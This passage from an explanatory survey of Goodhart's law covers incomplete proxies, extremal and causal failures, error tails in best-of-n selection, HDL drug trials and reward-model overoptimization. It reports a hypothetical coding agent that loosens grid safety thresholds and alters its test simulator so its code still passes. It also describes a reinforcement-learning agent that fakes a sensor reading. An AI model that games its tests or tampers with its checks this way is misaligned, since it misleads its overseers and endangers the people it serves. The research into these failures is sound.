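If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because the optimizer could otherwise lower it further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. This happens even if the proxy is accurate about the attributes it includes and does not penalize the omitted ones.

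Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about the sum of four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity take more effort, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none of them can fall below zero.

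| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, a small gain in revenue reduces diversity by only a seventh of that gain. When revenue reaches 7 and diversity has dropped to 1, the same small gain reduces diversity by seven times the gain.

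A test that raised revenue while holding diversity and well-being steady would correctly find that each unit of revenue adds one unit to the goal. But the optimizer's change is not an intervention on revenue in Woodward's sense, because it also affects the goal by reducing diversity and well-being. The test result remains true, but it doesn't measure the total effect of the optimizer's change on the goal.

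An optimizer may even change the test. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid. Its proxy depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. The proxy improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

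Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can become arbitrarily large for every incomplete proxy. First, for any level of the goal, the possible states that reach that level must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

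The conclusion can fail if either condition does. Suppose there are only two attributes, people care about their sum, and the sum can't exceed 10. An optimizer could then keep raising the first attribute and lowering the second while the goal stayed at 10, because each unit added to the first would always take just one unit from the second. Or suppose that diversity and well-being in the recommender can't fall below 4. Revenue and engagement then end at about 5.8 each, and the goal ends at about 19.7, above its starting value of 16.

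The optimizer also does no harm if it holds the omitted attributes fixed, but in this example it then couldn't improve anything, because the starting state already uses all the resources. Another remedy in the paper is to keep changing the proxy. People could start with revenue and engagement, the best attributes to increase at first, and stop or choose other attributes when all four reach 5. This works only if the optimizer wastes no resources and moves slowly enough for people to notice when the trade stops being worthwhile.

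The most doubtful assumption is probably that everything competes. Some omitted attributes help the proxy, which gives an optimizer a reason to protect them up to a point. For example, a recommender loses revenue when unhappy users leave, so optimizing for revenue gives it some reason to keep users happy. But people who rely on this need to know that the attribute still helps at the extreme, which is the same kind of extrapolation they were trying to justify for the proxy.

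### Average error and error at the optimum

Suppose tests on random outputs find that the discrepancy ξ has an average size of 0.01. An output with probability p adds only p times the size of its discrepancy to that average, so its discrepancy can be as large as 0.01/p, which is 10,000 for an output that occurs once in a million draws.

The average error does provide a guarantee when selection is weak. Best-of-n selection can raise each output's probability at most n-fold, so it can raise the average error at most n-fold too. If the average error starts at 0.01, it can reach at most 0.04 with four candidates. With a million candidates the limit is 10,000, which is useless in most applications. The actual error may be far smaller, depending on the tails of its distribution.

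The sign of the error also matters, but a test of average error size treats overrating an output by 5 and underrating it by 5 as equally bad. Since M = G + ξ, a positive error raises an output's proxy score, so an optimizer tends to select overrated outputs over underrated ones. Testing on random outputs therefore gives the least information about the errors an optimizer is most likely to find.

Marklund and colleagues prove a related result about agents that know their environment well. In their model, random behaviour is useless but safe, because causing a catastrophe takes competence. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed proxy does worse than one that acts at random, unless the proxy contains a great deal of information about the goal. The required amount grows as the chance that any particular outcome is achievable shrinks. For example, if that chance is at most one in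 a million and other values in the formula are moderate, the proxy needs at least about 2 million bits.

Two million bits is less than 300 kilobytes, so the result is alarming only if the real figures are much more extreme. Marklund and colleagues argue that they are, since a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes to describe. Their theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. They relax this assumption by letting an agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but still not between groups. People's judgments probably generalize better than that, but nobody knows how well they generalize to outcomes unlike any people have seen.

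The same paper proves that limited optimization can beat random behaviour even when the proxy contains very little information about the goal, provided that someone chooses the right proxy and the right amount of optimization. Best-of-4 selection in Gans's example is one such case. But the proxy score keeps rising beyond four, so nobody could tell from the score alone that they should stop there.

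Adding more random tests is an inefficient way to find the errors that matter. A tester would need about 3 million draws to have a 95% chance of seeing an output that occurs once in a million. Examining the outputs that the optimizer selects could reveal these errors much sooner, as long as people can judge the outputs' quality and producing them isn't itself harmful.

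## Telling a change of regime from a mistaken causal model

When a proxy fails at high values, people may have misunderstood what causes what, or understood it correctly but pushed the proxy past the point where its relation to the goal changes. Manheim and Garrabrant call these causal and extremal failure and divide each into subtypes.

### Two ways to fail at the extreme

In the subtype called model insufficiency, one relation holds everywhere, but people have learned a simplified version of it. Suppose the goal G at dose d is d − d²/100, and someone has measured it only for doses between 0 and 1. In that range, the straight line G = d is off by at most 0.01. At a dose of 100, the line gives 100, but the true value is 0. More precise measurements between 0 and 1 would have revealed the squared term.

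In a change of regime, the relation itself differs on the two sides of a boundary, a:

G = M + x, when M ≤ a

G = M + y, when M > a

If a is 100, x is 0 and y is −30, the goal is 100 when the proxy is 100, but only 71 when the proxy is 101. No measurement at or below 100, however precise, would reveal the drop. In this formula the goal still rises one for one with the proxy above 100, so it reaches 170 when the proxy is 200. A change of regime makes strong optimization fail only if raising the proxy stops helping the goal beyond the boundary, as when extra nitrogen damages a crop.

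Manheim and Garrabrant give two examples involving wind. In the first, instruments may read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits, which changes the relation between the reading and the damage a storm does. In the second, wind speed depends on height differently within the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, than above it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that such sharp changes make extremal failure harder to anticipate than regressional failure, in which selection merely picks up noise.

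### Three ways to get the causes wrong

Causal failure requires an intervention, and Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where someone might make one:

- A shared cause of the proxy and the goal. Two tests may agree partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, that source of agreement shrinks, and a score on one test says less about the other.
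- An intermediary between the goal and the proxy. Learning affects what pupils write, and what they write determines their scores. A teacher who dictates the answers raises the scores without affecting learning.
- The proxy itself, which they call metric manipulation. A teacher simply changes the grades.

Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, built a small simulation of metric manipulation in which a dog in Scotland wants to walk in the sun without its coat. The dog can see a barometer that is right 90% of the time, and it can press a button that sets the reading to high. The button doesn't affect the weather.

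Ashton trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and DQN, on this problem ten times each, with the air pressure hidden. A2C learned every time to wait for a high reading, while DQN learned every time to press the button when the reading was low, and earned about half as much reward. Ashton suspects DQN failed because it learns from stored experience that leaves out earlier button presses, so it mixes up genuine high readings with forced ones. The barometer has only two settings, so the failure doesn't depend on reaching an extreme.

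### Experiments that separate them

Three experiments can help distinguish a non-causal proxy from a cause that stops working at high values. The table shows the result each would give in a simple case.

| Experiment | The proxy is not a cause | The proxy is a cause with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small intervention at ordinary values | The goal does not change | The goal improves |
| Selecting cases with naturally extreme values | The goal is still good | The goal is worse than the trend predicts |
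| A graded series of larger and larger pushes | No improvement at any step | Improvement at first, then none, or harm |

Each experiment can mislead. A small intervention may have an effect too small to detect. Natural extremes may have unusual causes that themselves harm the goal, as with Robert Wadlow, whose pituitary disorder may have limited his ability at basketball as much as his height did. A graded series can miss a boundary beyond its last step, and if it does reach the boundary, the step that crosses it may do damage.

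### Raising "good" cholesterol

High-density lipoproteins (HDL) are particles that carry cholesterol in the blood, and doctors long regarded the cholesterol in them as protective. *HDL in Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* (Casula, Colpani and colleagues, 2021) reviews observational studies in which each extra milligram per decilitre (mg/dL) of HDL cholesterol was associated with about 2% less coronary disease in men and 3% less in women, even after adjustment for age, smoking and several other factors. HDL cholesterol was therefore an obvious proxy for a healthy heart, and companies developed drugs to raise it.

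Genes provide the small intervention, because people inherit variants more or less at random and some variants raise HDL cholesterol for life. *CANHEART* describes one that should have reduced heart attacks by 13% if the observational relation were causal. Carriers' odds of a heart attack were 0.99 times those of other people (uncertainty range 0.88 to 1.11), which just excludes the predicted 0.87. In a score that combined many variants, a typical-sized increase in HDL cholesterol (one standard deviation) went with odds 0.93 times as high, compared with 0.62 in observational data. The range for the score was wide, from 0.68 to 1.26, so a modest benefit remains possible.

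The same method can detect a causal effect, as it did for low-density lipoprotein (LDL), the "bad" cholesterol. A comparable genetic increase in LDL multiplied the odds of a heart attack by 2.13.

Some variants don't fit this picture. *HDL Is Not Dead Yet* describes two common variants that reduce the activity of CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL. These variants raise HDL cholesterol and are associated with less heart disease. But a rare variant in another gene raises HDL cholesterol and is associated with more heart disease. Drugs that block CETP also tend to lower LDL, so the CETP variants may protect the heart other than through HDL. That would violate Woodward's condition that an intervention affect the outcome only through the variable under test.

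People with naturally extreme HDL cholesterol levels give a different result from the one in the table. In several large studies, people with very high levels weren't healthy, as they should have been if HDL cholesterol were only a marker of good health. Casula and colleagues report that among patients who had already had a coronary event, risk was lowest at around 60–69 mg/dL and higher both below 40 and above 80. The higher risk above 80 might be explained by small groups with inherited, very high levels of poorly working HDL.

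Trials of CETP-blocking drugs make up a rough graded series:

| Drug | Rise in HDL cholesterol | Fall in LDL cholesterol | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalcetrapib | up to 30% | none | Trial stopped for lack of benefit |
| Torcetrapib | over 70% | 20% | Trial stopped after more deaths and cardiovascular events |
| Evacetrapib | up to 125% | 25–30% | Trial stopped for lack of benefit |
| Anacetrapib | up to 138% | 30–40% | 9% fewer cardiovascular events over four years |

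Dalcetrapib is the cleanest test of raising HDL because it did not change LDL, and it did not help. Torcetrapib also affected blood pressure and adrenal hormones, which may explain the harm it did. Casula and colleagues attribute anacetrapib's modest benefit mostly to its effect on cholesterol outside HDL. So there is no good evidence that a moderate rise in HDL helps and a larger one fails, as there would be if the drugs had simply raised HDL too far.

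The best diagnosis is probably a causal mistake close to metric manipulation. CETP blockers load more cholesterol into each HDL particle but hardly change the number of particles, and these larger particles may protect arteries less well. But the relation also fails among people whose HDL cholesterol is naturally extreme, which a causal mistake alone doesn't explain. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the forms of failure often occur together, and this case seems to involve both a causal mistake and a change of regime.

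### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models, AI systems that write out their working before they answer, show the opposite pattern. Up to a point, more working makes their answers better. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports experiments that made models reason for longer and longer. Accuracy rose at first, then fell from 87.3% at an average of 1,100 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning to 70.3% at an average of 15,980. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports a similar rise and fall in several other studies.

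*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that one model's correct reasoning was much shorter on average than its incorrect reasoning. Length may do harm, because the model finds the right answer, wrongly rejects it while checking, and gives another. Or the error may cause the length, because the model was already on the wrong track and kept going when it got stuck. The experiments that forced extra reasoning give stronger evidence than this comparison of naturally long and short reasoning, because they changed the length themselves. They suggest that longer reasoning does improve accuracy, but only up to a point, so this is an extremal failure.

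### Cases that fit both descriptions

The size of the push is only a rough guide to the type of failure. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. One windmill hardly changes the wind, but many in one area can slow it enough to invalidate the model. A small intervention would reveal no problem, and a series of larger and larger ones would show shrinking gains, much as in an extremal failure. They still class this failure as causal because the planner's action changes the relation. The selection test supports this classification, since someone who merely picks the windiest places on a map doesn't slow the wind there.

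Manheim's post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* says that when people misunderstand the causes and then optimize too hard, the failure may be regressional or extremal. Manheim reserves "causal" for cases in which the action changes the causal structure, such as removing birds because they eat crops, while overlooking that they also eat pests. A reader asked whether this just meant that a causal model had moved outside its domain of validity, and Manheim partly agreed.

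The hardest case to classify is a hidden variable that stayed constant in every test and changes only at the extreme. Suppose that N units of nitrogen raise yield by N units, but that above 5 units dissolved salts build up and reduce yield by 3(N − 5). At N = 8 the gain is 8 and the loss is 9, so yield is one unit lower than with no fertilizer. Two advisers can predict the same yield for every dose and still disagree about what happens above 5 units. One who doesn't know about the salt sees a change of regime, while one who measures it sees a cause that the other left out.

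Manheim and Garrabrant's categories allow this overlap. When people ignore an additional cause of the proxy or the goal, Manheim and Garrabrant call the result a change of regime if that cause contains "some nonlinearity", and model insufficiency if its distribution merely differs from the error distribution people had assumed.

An experiment can still make the distinction useful. If the farmer flushes out the salt and 8 units of nitrogen now raise the yield by 8, then the salt caused the limit, not the nitrogen itself. The farmer could then raise the yield further by controlling both. But someone has to suspect salt first, and no test below 5 units would give them a reason to.

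Rabel, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems*, analyse a similar ambiguity. In their example, temperature affects an outcome only above freezing. If winter temperatures never rise above 0 °C, the winter data show no relation, while the summer data show a clear one. Someone could say that winter has a different mechanism, or that one mechanism operates all year and the data from each season cover a different part of it.

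If the two datasets share some temperatures, people can check whether the outcome responds differently at the same temperature, which would show that the mechanism had really changed. If they don't overlap, it is much harder to tell, although knowledge of the surrounding causes sometimes helps. Rabel and colleagues think this may explain why robust mechanisms seem to change in extreme events such as droughts. In *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts*, Rabel and Runge (2025) add that it is not always possible to tell from data even whether a single unchanging model produced them. This problem is hardest when an optimizer reaches a new extreme, because no earlier data overlap with it.

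### Criticism and a rival typology

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the four categories are defined in different ways. Some definitions are statistical, while the adversarial one refers to agents and their aims, so it is hard to show that the categories cover everything without overlapping. The critic later accepted that this may be the best anyone can do, but maintained two other objections. The first is that regressional failure isn't really Goodhart's law, because an imperfect measure that stays equally imperfect at high values hasn't collapsed. The second is that the adversarial category is too broad. Manheim replied that the paper had already called that category less clear than the others, and that later work had traced failures among several agents to the single-agent types.

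Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, proposes an alternative that defines every failure as a mistake about a causal diagram:

- Structure: which variables affect which. For example, the plaques found in Alzheimer's disease may be a symptom rather than a cause, in which case removing them need not help.
- Function: the shape of each effect. Biologists once expected an animal's energy use to grow with the 2/3 power of its mass, but Max Kleiber's measurements pointed to the 3/4 power.
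- Randomness: how chance varies. Planners who underestimate how often very severe accidents happen will prepare too little for them.

Mateusz counts causal failure as a mistake about structure and extremal failure as a special case of a mistake about function. A further division is based on why the diagram was wrong. People may have learned it wrongly, the world may have changed since, or their own intervention may have had effects that the diagram left out. The windmills belong in the last group however many there are, so this division is better than treating the size of the push as a clue.

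However, whether the salt mistake is about structure or function depends on which variables someone chose to draw. Omitting salt from the diagram is a mistake about structure. But Mateusz also allows people to collapse intermediate variables into a single arrow, and then the arrow from nitrogen to yield has the wrong shape, which is a mistake about function. Mateusz acknowledges a related difficulty, which is that an intervention on a diagram's variables can't, strictly speaking, change the diagram, but its structure can appear to break if it omits a variable that matters.

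### Different faults, different remedies

Even a rough diagnosis is useful, because pushing a proxy less hard doesn't fix a causal mistake. A smaller dose of dalcetrapib would not have protected anyone's heart. The remedy is to find out what does affect the goal. When Ashton gave DQN the air pressure itself as an input, the agent stopped pressing the button and found the best strategy in all ten runs. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends checking that the proxy causes the goal before intervening on it, or else only choosing among existing cases.

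Manheim thinks causal mistakes are harder to avoid through caution. An AI system might try to limit its side effects, but it would predict those effects with the same mistaken model that led to the bad plan. A reader objected that a good system would account for uncertainty in its causal model and act conservatively when the risk was high. That would help with uncertainty the system can recognize, but not with a variable that both it and its designers have overlooked. Manheim also expected such mistakes to appear after deployment rather than in toy worlds, where the causes are well specified. Ashton's simulation shows that a toy world can reveal them if someone builds it for that purpose.

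When a cause is real but works only up to a limit, people need to test it at higher values, have a theory that predicts the limit, or avoid pushing the cause too far. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not so high that it leads to drastically different conditions. One method is quantilization, which picks at random from, say, the best 10% of ordinary options instead of taking the very best. Manheim advises checking results independently before moving far, especially into untested areas.

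Limiting how long a model reasons works only if people can tell how much reasoning is too much. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* finds that the best length differs from problem to problem, so a limit that suits easy problems may cut off a hard one too soon. Length alone also doesn't show when reasoning has become harmful. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes extra reasoning that only wastes computation from extra reasoning that makes the answer wrong, and argues that making reasoning more efficient won't by itself fix the errors.

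## How the tails of the proxy's error decide the outcome

A proxy can fall short of its goal even when people understand the causes and the regime stays the same, because selecting for high scores also selects for large errors. The harm from this regressional failure depends largely on how common very large errors are.

### Light and heavy tails

The tails of a distribution are the parts far from its centre. Human height has light tails, so nobody is three times as tall as the average adult. Wealth has a heavy upper tail, so some people own many thousands of times the average. Two strangers with a combined height of 4 metres are probably both about 2 metres tall, whereas if two strangers have a combined fortune of 2 billion dollars, one of them probably owns nearly all of it.

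Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t above zero. Normal distributions are light-tailed. The chance of a value more than 5 standard deviations above the mean is about one in 3.5 million, and the chance of one more than 10 above is about one in 10²³. Power laws are heavy-tailed. If the chance of exceeding x is proportional to 1/x³, doubling x divides that chance by only eight, however large x is.

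### A vanishing correlation that does no harm

Suppose an optimizer accepts only outputs whose proxy score M = G + ξ exceeds a threshold m. What happens to the average goal value G among the accepted outputs as m rises?

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, solve the case in which G and ξ are jointly normal with averages of zero. If their variances are a and b and their covariance is c, the average goal at high thresholds is approximately

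m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

Suppose G and ξ are independent, so that c is zero, and have variances of 1 and 0.25. Among accepted outputs, the average goal is then about 0.8m, and the correlation between proxy and goal is about 2.24/m, or 0.22 at m = 10. The table gives more exact values.

| Threshold m | Average proxy | Average goal | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 1.96 | 0.58 |
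| 5 | 5.23 | 4.18 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 10.12 | 8.10 | 0.21 |

The goal accounts for four fifths of the proxy's variance, so on average it also accounts for four fifths of any high score. People can correct for the missing fifth, called the regressional shortfall, by multiplying the score by 0.8. The output with the highest score still has the highest expected goal value.

The correlation falls because the accepted scores bunch together just above the threshold. At m = 10, their standard deviation is 0.12, compared with 1.12 before selection. The goal still varies around 0.8M with a standard deviation of 0.45, so small differences in score are weak evidence of which accepted output is better. But all the accepted outputs are far better than an ordinary one.

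A falling correlation can therefore be a false alarm. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward during training and treats a drift toward zero as a sign of Goodhart's law. In the normal case, the correlation drifts toward zero even as the goal keeps rising, so anyone using this signal should also check the average goal.

### Four outcomes

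Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish four possible outcomes as the threshold rises toward the highest possible score:

| Outcome | Correlation among accepted outputs | Average goal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum | Power-law goal, error with a thinner tail |
| Benign | Approaches zero | Approaches its maximum | Normal goal and error |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Bounded goal, exponential or power-law error |
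| Strong | Not part of the definition | Approaches its minimum | Some cases where the error depends on the goal |

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses "weak" and "strong" differently. There, the outcome is weak if the correlation is near zero and strong if it is negative. Normally distributed error therefore gives a weak outcome even though the goal rises without limit, and power-law error can give a strong outcome even if the average goal never falls below its starting value. The rest of this section uses Majka and El-Mhamdi's terms.

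### Errors with heavier tails

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also study a goal equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, with an independent error. The table compares two errors, each averaging 0.15. One follows an exponential distribution. The other is always at least 0.1 and exceeds any x above 0.1 with probability (0.1/x)³.

| Threshold m | Average goal, exponential error | Average goal, power-law error |
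|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The average goal value levels off at 0.85 when the error is exponential. With a power-law error, it rises to about 0.92 and then falls back to 0.50, the average without any optimization.

This is because a high score can come from a good output or from a large error. To pass a threshold m, a worthless output (G = 0) needs an error 1 larger than a perfect output (G = 1) does. With the exponential error, the perfect output is 786 times as likely to pass as the worthless one at every threshold above 1. With the power-law error, it is 1,331 times as likely to pass at m = 1.1, but only 8 times as likely at m = 2 and 1.03 times as likely at m = 100, where passing is almost no evidence of quality.

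Before selection, the proxy with the power-law error has a correlation of 0.96 with the goal and the other has 0.89, so ordinary tests would favour the wrong proxy. For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it may be counterproductive to select a share of candidates smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation before selection. By this rule, selecting the top 14% requires a correlation of 0.99, and selecting the top 1% requires 0.99995. The rule is only a rough guide. It gives 30% for the example in the table, where the average goal peaks when about 8% of candidates pass.

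The pattern extends to best-of-n selection. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a bounded goal and an independent error. As the number of candidates grows, the goal's average value eventually approaches its maximum if the error is normal, levels off if the error's tail is exponential, and returns to where it started if the tail is a power law.

The outcome also depends on the goal's tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that if the goal G and the error ξ both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top outputs approaches 1. Kwa and colleagues prove two general results for goals with no upper limit, assuming the goal and error are independent. If the error's tail is lighter than every exponential, the average goal rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average goal returns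 to its starting value, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart.

### When the error depends on the goal

Independence means that the size of the proxy's error on an output is unrelated to how good the output is. This assumption is often unrealistic, since people may find bad outputs harder to judge than good ones.

Even normally distributed errors can be harmful if they depend on the goal. Gui and colleagues prove that if the error is normal but its spread varies with the goal, strong selection leads to whichever goal value has the largest spread. If the worst outputs have the most variable errors, best-of-n selection ends up choosing them. In one of their simulations of this kind, the proxy still ranked up to 83% of pairs correctly.

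Kwa and colleagues give a related example. The goal is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 if the goal lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every goal value, but most outputs above a high threshold are mediocre, because only mediocre outputs can have a positive error. Kwa and colleagues say the average goal approaches 0 as the threshold rises. It actually approaches 1, because outputs near the top of the mediocre range can reach the threshold with a slightly smaller error, but they are right that it no longer rises without limit.

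Dependence between the goal and the error can also reverse the effect of tail weight, so that a lighter tail gives a worse outcome. Majka and El-Mhamdi consider a goal that is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, and make large errors likely only when the goal is close to zero. If the error exceeds x with an overall probability of 1/x², the average goal among outputs that score above 100 is about 0.0001. If the error has the lighter tail 1/x⁴, the average falls to about 0.00000001.

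In the heavier-tailed case of this model, an output with goal G has an error above 100 with probability e^(−9,999G). That probability is 37% for a goal of 0.0001 and practically zero for a goal of 1. In the lighter-tailed case, the goal must be about 10,000 times smaller to give the same probability. Large errors are rarer overall in the lighter-tailed case, but the outputs that have them are worse.

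El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every goal value, but its tail is slightly heavier for worse outputs. As the threshold rises, the average goal value of the outputs that pass it falls without limit. Someone who measured only the error's average and variance would see no difference between the errors for good outputs and those for bad ones.

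### What tests of real reward models found

Kwa and colleagues examined how two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, scored samples of text. Pythia's scores for random text looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Starling's scores for 30,000 random texts were ambiguous because of an outlier. The researchers also searched for texts that Starling would score highest. The best one they found scored only about 1.9 points above the chat model's usual level, although the chat model would almost never write it.

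These results suggest that the proxy M has light tails, but they don't measure the tails of the error ξ. Kwa and colleagues think that a light-tailed proxy usually has a light-tailed error, but they could search only a tiny fraction of the possible texts. They also note that strong optimization of small reward models reduced quality in earlier experiments, which shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Their preferred explanation is that the errors depend on quality.

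Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found evidence of such dependence. They scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and an AI model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. When they do, and the scores are normally distributed, the highest-scoring answer must eventually be a wrong one as the number of candidates grows.

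Gui and colleagues checked directly whether high-scoring answers were correct. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, 65 combinations in all. In six of these, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than average, and all six involved the same set of programming problems. For one of these reward models, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one reduced accuracy by 17 percentage points.

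The accuracy of high-scoring answers and the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy both predicted very well where limiting the number of candidates would help. The spread of the highest scores, measured without checking correctness, predicted this worse than chance, which is a reason for caution in judging a reward model by the tail of its scores alone.

### Extrapolating a tail

A sample of errors might show how common even larger errors are. Extreme value theory, which Bodik used in studying extreme treatments, offers a way to estimate this. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, explain that above a high threshold u, the tails of most well-known distributions approximately follow one formula:

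P(X > x, given X > u) ≈ (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ)

Here σ sets the scale and γ sets the weight of the tail. The tail is heavy if γ is positive and exponential if γ is zero, and X has an upper limit if γ is negative. Statisticians estimate σ and γ from the values above u, then apply the formula to larger values.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 measured errors exceed 10 and σ is 1. The error that one output in a million exceeds is then 14.2 if γ is −0.2, 19.2 if γ is 0, and 36.5 if γ is 0.2. With only 100 values above the threshold, the usual estimate of γ has a standard error of about 0.1, so we could hardly rule out any of these figures from the data. *Anomaly detection using surprisals* (2026) notes that very heavy tails make γ harder to estimate and extrapolation less reliable.

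The method depends on three assumptions:

- The tail eventually takes the form in the formula.
- The threshold is high enough for the tail to have nearly reached that form. Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, show that a further condition, on how quickly this happens, determines how far people can extrapolate.
- The new extremes come from the same distribution as the data.

Applying the method to a proxy is harder still. Measuring ξ requires measuring G, which people can usually do for only some outputs. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) avoids the problem by estimating the tail of the proxy scores instead, but those scores don't show whether a high-scoring output is good. An optimizer that produces new kinds of output also violates the third assumption, because its outputs no longer come from the distribution that people sampled.

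### Can anyone locate the breaking point in advance?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the point at which optimization starts to do harm "cannot be located ex ante", or in advance. They apply the argument to general-purpose AI systems:

1. Nobody can fully express human goals in mathematics, so every proxy differs from its goal.
2. The result of strong optimization depends on the tail of this difference relative to the tail of the goal.
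3. Since nobody can write the goal down, nobody can know the tail of the difference.
4. The difference can grow in many ways that the proxy doesn't constrain, so a heavy tail is a plausible default.
5. AI developers therefore can't locate the breaking point and need a limit on optimization.

The first premise is probably true, but a difference between proxy and goal need not do harm, as the normal case shows.

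The second premise is broader than the theorems that support it. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions. Most also assume that the error is independent of the goal, and when it isn't, an error with a lighter tail can be worse.

The theorems also describe selecting high values of M from a fixed distribution, not interventions that raise M directly, such as changing pupils' grades in the register. Maier and colleagues model training as selection from a distribution of possible trained systems, but real training also changes that distribution. The method of optimization matters too. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that for a broad class of tails, best-of-n selection avoids the severe failures possible in training that only penalizes divergence from the original model.

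The third premise is mistaken because a goal can be measured without being written down. People can often recognize a correct program or a good answer without a formula for quality, and Gui and colleagues used such judgments to study the top of the score distribution. Such judgments are much harder to make when a goal's results take years to appear.

Yano and colleagues even estimate a breaking point without checking any answers. If correct and wrong answers have normally distributed scores, with averages μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, and wrong answers have the lower average but the larger spread, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

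n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

They estimate these quantities by fitting two normal distributions to the scores and assuming the one with the higher average represents correct answers. Stopping at the estimated point improved accuracy in cases where adding more candidates lowered it.

The breaking point can therefore sometimes be predicted, but the estimate is very sensitive to σ_w. If the averages differ by 1 and σ_c is 1, the formula puts the breaking point at about 7 candidates when σ_w is 1.5, about 3,000 when it is 1.25, and about 270,000 when it is 1.2. The formula also assumes that the scores stay normally distributed far into the tail. Yano and colleagues say that distributions far from normal, and cases where wrong answers have the higher average, need more study.

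The evidence for the fourth premise is mixed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose proxy underestimates how addictive its content is. The proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but the version of the recommender with the highest proxy score, out of 100,000, achieved less than 2% of the best available goal value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that feedback between an algorithm and its users may produce heavy tails, but they don't consider the simulation compelling evidence. Kwa and colleagues' measurements suggest light tails in two reward models, and Gui and colleagues found no failure among the highest scores in 59 of their 65 combinations.

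A heavy tail may also do no harm until optimization goes far beyond any realistic amount. Gui and colleagues consider Student's t-distributions, whose power-law tails become thinner as the degrees of freedom increase. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, the harm was clear within 512 candidates. With 30, the average value of the goal was still rising at 512, and it would need around 10³² candidates to fall back toward its starting value by a comparable amount.

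A narrower version of the conclusion still holds. Data alone can't locate a breaking point that lies beyond the data. Gui and colleagues prove a form of this for best-of-n selection. Suppose two proxies behave identically except among the top one in a million scores. With 100 candidates, their average results can differ by at most 0.01% of the goal's range. With a million candidates, they can differ by up to 63%. Someone who has tested only the best of 100 therefore has almost no chance of telling a safe proxy from a disastrous one.

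Maier and colleagues suggest stopping optimization early enough to leave a safety margin, but no one can tell how large that margin is without knowing where the breaking point is. Developers could instead stop at the edge of the range they have tested, which doesn't require knowing the breaking point.

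## What happened when learned rewards were optimized hard

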